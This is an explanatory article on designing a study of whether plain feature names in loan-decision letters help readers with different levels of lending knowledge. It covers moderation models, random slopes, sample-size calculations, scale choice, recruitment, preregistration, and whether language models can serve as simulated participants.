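Participants should take a ten-question test on lending before they see any letters, because they could learn some of the answers from the letters. The test should cover how lenders assess people in general and leave out the terms that appear in the letters. If it included those terms, the study might show only that people who already know a term such as DTI don't need it explained.

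The researchers should also record participants' education and give them a short numeracy test. They could recruit equal numbers of people who have never borrowed, people who have recently applied for a loan, and people who process loan applications for a living. Without the recent applicants, the study would miss a benefit that is greatest for people who know a little about loans.

### The moderation equation

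A simple equation describes how knowledge might change the benefit of clear names:

Y = b₀ + b₁U + b₂M + b₃UM + error

Y is the percentage of quiz questions that a person answers correctly. U is 0 for column names and 1 for plain names. M is the person's score on the lending test, from 0 to 10. The term UM is U multiplied by M, and its coefficient, b₃, measures moderation.

Suppose the researchers estimate that b₀ is 40, b₁ is 25, b₂ is 4 and b₃ is −2.

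| Lending test score | Column names | Plain names | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 3 | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
| 7 | 68% | 79% | 11 points |
| 10 | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

Someone who scores 0 on the lending test gets 40% of the quiz right with column names (b₀) and 65% with plain names, a gain of 25 percentage points (b₁). Each extra point on the lending test raises the quiz score with column names by 4 percentage points (b₂) and reduces the gain from plain names by 2 percentage points (b₃). If b₃ were 0, everyone would gain 25 percentage points from plain names, however much they knew about lending.

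b₁ is the gain for people who score 0, but it is easy to mistake it for the average gain. Here b₁ is 25, but if the average lending score is 5, the average gain is 15 points. A reader's comment on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman describes this mistake in a paper that reported that leadership helped hospitals learn from safety problems, and helped small hospitals more. According to the comment, the paper's estimates were roughly +1 for leadership and −1 for the interaction with being a large hospital, so leadership had no apparent effect in large hospitals. Researchers can avoid the problem by subtracting the average score from M, which makes b₁ the gain for a person with average knowledge.

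The equation also assumes that every point of knowledge changes the gain by the same amount. If people who know a little gain the most, a straight line could not show this at all. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) warn about this assumption in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. Comparing the average gains of the three groups would be a simple check.

If people with more education also know more about lending, b₃ could reflect either their education or their knowledge of lending. Adding education to the equation by itself allows for graduates getting higher scores, but not for graduates gaining more or less from plain names. To allow for that, the researchers would also have to add an interaction term, education multiplied by U.

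### Scoring higher and gaining more

People differ in how well they do on the quiz and in how much plain names help them. The following readers show the difference:

| Reader | Column names | Plain names | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| B | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| D | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

A and B have very different scores but gain equally. C and D start with the same score, but only D gains. In a mixed-effects model, a random intercept allows for differences like the one between A and B, and a random slope allows for differences like the one between C and D. For answer i from person j, the model is:

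Yᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁Uᵢⱼ + b₂Mⱼ + b₃UᵢⱼMⱼ + u₀ⱼ + u₁ⱼUᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

The random intercept, u₀ⱼ, is how far a person's score with column names is above or below what their knowledge predicts, and the random slope, u₁ⱼ, is the same difference for their gain.

In the October study, Rossberg and colleagues used random intercepts but no random slopes, so their models couldn't show whether some people gained more from clearer features than others.

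Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope*, explain why a test of moderation should include u₁ⱼ. Leaving it out means assuming that knowledge explains every difference in how much people gain. If that is false, the analysis counts several answers from one unusually responsive reader as separate pieces of evidence, and the standard error of b₃ is too small.

They tested this on 30 interactions in survey data from 28 countries, such as whether a country's level of development changes the link between education and fear of crime. Adding the random slope reduced the t-ratio, an estimate divided by its standard error, by 42% on average. That would lower a t-ratio of 2.5, which is normally significant, to a nonsignificant 1.45. In their simulations, omitting the random slope led to overconfident results even when the moderator explained 95% of the variation in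 slopes, and the problem grew with the number of observations in each country. In a user study of explanations, each reader corresponds to a country, so the random slope matters more when each reader answers more questions.

The analysis also needs random slopes for features, because a plain name may help far more for "DTI" than for "tenure", and the difference between novices and experts may also vary by feature. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) recommends including every random effect that the design justifies, which here includes both kinds of variation.

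### How many people?

Imagine a simpler study in which half of the participants see column names, the other half see plain names, and everyone answers one question. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 and there are N participants, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 2/√N. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations:

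N = (2 × 2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 350

When about half the answers are right, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this effect is 15 points.

Now suppose the researchers also want to know whether novices gain more than experts. They have to compare two differences, each based on half of the participants, and this doubles the standard error to 4/√N. The interaction is probably also smaller than the average effect. If novices gain about 19 points and experts about 11, the average is 15 points, and the difference between the groups is about half of that, or 0.15 standard deviations:

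N = (4 × 2.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 5,600

This is 16 times as many people. The rule comes from Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, who stresses that it depends on the size of the interaction:

| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 11 points | Half the average gain | 5,600 |
| 22.5 points | 7.5 points | Equal to the average gain | 1,400 |
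| 30 points | 0 points | Twice the average gain | 350 |

Moderation is therefore cheap to detect if plain names help only novices, and very expensive if they help everyone but help novices somewhat more.

*Interaction analyses* (2019) is consistent with Gelman's figure of 16 times as many people, but it measures size by correlation. On that measure, Gelman's half-size interaction is a quarter of the size of the main effect, and the paper also recommends 16 times as many people for an interaction of that size. It recommends four times as many when the interaction's correlation is half that of the main effect.

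A study with only 350 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting the 7.5-point difference. Gelman's simulation shows that statistically significant estimates in such a study are more than three times too large on average, so researchers who did detect the difference would probably report it as about 25 points.

### Getting more from each person

Asking each person several questions about both sets of names greatly reduces the number of people needed. Someone who is good at quizzes does well with both, and the comparison of their two scores removes this advantage. More questions also average out lucky guesses. For an interaction of 0.15, the approximate number of people is:

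N = 4 × (2.8 / 0.15)² × (2(1 − ρ)/k + τ²)

Here k is the number of questions a person answers with each set of names, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. The last term, τ, is the standard deviation of the random slope.

Stable differences explained most of the variation in the October ratings, but they probably matter less for single right-or-wrong answers. The table assumes 20%.

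| Questions with each set of names | Equal gains at the same level of knowledge (τ = 0) | Varying gains (τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 560 | 680 |
| 8 | 280 | 400 |
| 16 | 140 | 260 |

With eight questions, the study needs about 400 people instead of 5,600. If the researchers left out the random slope, they might think 280 were enough, and would find moderation that didn't exist about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

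The number of features also limits what the study can detect. Suppose the difference between novices' and experts' gains varies across features with a standard deviation of 0.15. With four features, that variation would leave the average difference so uncertain that even a million participants would not give the study an 80% chance of detecting it. With 24 features, about 600 participants would be enough.

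With two main outcomes, the study has two chances of a false positive. A simple correction is to require a p-value below .025 for each, which raises the required sample to about 810 people. The researchers should recruit 900 for the main group to allow for exclusions. Half would read short letters and half long ones, so the same sample could test whether length changes the benefit. It would be too small to test whether the effect of length differs between novices and experts.

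The smaller groups need far fewer people because the researchers use them to measure averages. With eight questions for each version, about 40 people would be enough to detect an average gain of 15 points, so 100 each in the definitions and replacement groups would be generous. The group without explanations needs about 200 because the researchers have to compare its gain with the main group's.

### The same step, two different gains

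Suppose plain names raise novices' scores from 50% to 73% and experts' scores from 88% to 95%. Novices gain 23 percentage points and experts gain 7, so knowledge seems to reduce the benefit. But a mixed-effects model for right-or-wrong answers usually works in log-odds:

| Readers | Column names | Plain names | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% (log-odds 0) | 73% (log-odds 1) | 23 | 1 |
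| Experts | 88% (log-odds 2) | 95% (log-odds 3) | 7 | 1 |

On this scale, both groups gain the same amount, so there is no moderation. Changing the scale can even reverse the direction of moderation. Rohrer and Arslan simulate a mentoring programme that reduces the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The reduction is larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers in log-odds.

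They argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A bank that wants as many customers as possible to understand its letters should use percentage points, because 23 more readers in every hundred is a bigger improvement than 7. A psychologist who thinks of understanding as a continuous quantity behind the right and wrong answers might prefer log-odds. The researchers should choose percentage points as the main scale before they see the data, and report the results on both scales.

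A harder quiz would also help, because it would leave experts room to improve, so the pilot should include questions that loan officers often get wrong. Ratings can also hide a difference when people give both versions the highest rating. However, if plain names helped novices and made experts do worse, the two effects would have opposite signs on either scale, so this kind of expertise reversal wouldn't depend on which scale is used.

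### Finding the readers and fixing the rules

Many studies of explanations recruit whoever is easiest to find. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models. An online panel is more varied, but most of its members aren't waiting for a loan decision. The researchers could find recent loan applicants through banks and debt-advice charities, and use a panel mainly for people who have never borrowed.

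Loan officers would be the hardest to recruit. Kenny and colleagues tested simulated participants using a study that had recruited 70 healthcare professionals. If the proposed study had 70 loan officers and 740 other people, its chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference between the two groups would fall from 80% to about 40%. It would still almost certainly detect a 15-point difference, so a small group of experts could be enough to show whether plain names are nearly useless to them.

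Before collecting data, the researchers should preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, analysis and rules for excluding people. This is especially important for moderation because there are so many characteristics to try. Even if clear names had the same effect on everyone, ten independent tests of possible moderators would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The researchers should therefore formally test only two moderators, lending knowledge and length, and correct for testing both. They can report estimates for education and numeracy as ideas for later studies.

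The researchers can reasonably exclude people who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. Excluding people who fail practice questions about the letters is riskier, because it would remove the readers whom plain names might help most. The researchers should also report how many people stop partway through each version, since those who give up on the column names may be the most confused.

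Interviews can show why people answer as they do. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people before their online experiment and found that access to more explanations did not reliably correct misunderstandings. They used this finding to design their chatbot. In the proposed study, interviewers could ask roughly a dozen novices and a dozen loan officers to explain a letter in their own words, which is close to how Rossberg and colleagues define understanding.

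### Is it worth the trouble?

The full study would require almost 900 hours of paid time (1,300 people at 40 minutes each), plus the work of writing and testing the questions. A bank that only wants to know whether new names help its customers on average could test 40 or 50 customers, with enough features and questions. The larger study makes sense for researchers who want to know whether the benefit depends on the reader, because many small studies of that question would mostly produce noise.

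A more serious objection is that paid participants read letters that don't affect them. A refused applicant may be upset, read only the first line, or study every word. To see what real applicants do, a bank could randomly assign them letters with either column names or plain names, both accurate, and record how many phone for clarification or successfully correct an error in their records. The bank couldn't easily give them a long quiz, so this experiment would complement the controlled study. Fewer phone calls might mean that people understood the letter or that they gave up, and only the quiz could help to distinguish the two.

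### Could language models take part instead?

A language model could answer the whole quiz thousands of times for very little money. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave versions of five earlier studies to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and compared how the models and the original human participants ranked different kinds of explanation. The rankings matched fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.65.

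One of the five was the SafeLimit study by Warren and colleagues. Eight of the 14 models ranked its three conditions in the same order as people had, but a random order would match one time in six, and only the difference between the best and worst conditions was significant among people. The models had probably learned the formula for blood alcohol already, so Kenny and colleagues invented new data and replaced the feature names with labels such as "x1" and "x2". This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the names, which a study of feature names needs to test.

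Kenny and colleagues explain that a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. If it scores both versions of a letter 10 points too high, the better version still scores higher. The order can reverse when the errors differ by more than the true gap between the versions, so small effects are the hardest to rank correctly. They also point out that repeated answers from one model don't reproduce the differences between people, and recommend using models to complement user studies.

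Moderation depends on those differences, and simulated participants reproduce it less reliably than main effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), the figures were 76% and 27%. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so some of the original findings may have been wrong. But the models in the 156-experiment study also erred in the other direction, producing significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, according to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study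 did not involve human subjects*.

Newer models may do better, but a more capable model could be worse at simulating a novice. It may interpret "DTI" correctly even when instructed to answer as someone who knows nothing about lending. Suppose real novices gain 25 points from plain names and real experts gain 5. If simulated novices gain only 10 because the model can already interpret the original names, and simulated experts still gain 5, the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 5.

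Hullman and colleagues show that this kind of error can distort a coefficient even when most simulated answers are accurate. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting estimates were biased by about 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The bias comes from errors that vary with a characteristic in the analysis, which here would be knowledge.

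*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. This is another problem because the proposed study tests only the effect of small changes in wording.

Statistical methods can combine answers from people and models, using the human answers to estimate the models' errors so that these don't bias the result. The gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the estimates as precise as those from at most 11,275 human decisions. A similar gain here would replace about 100 of the 810 people.

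Models would be more useful in the pilot. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' written reasoning to check whether different groups might interpret a question differently. The researchers could also replace every feature name in the letters and the quiz with an invented word such as "florbance", then give both to a model. If the model still answers a question correctly, people could also answer it without knowing what the feature means.
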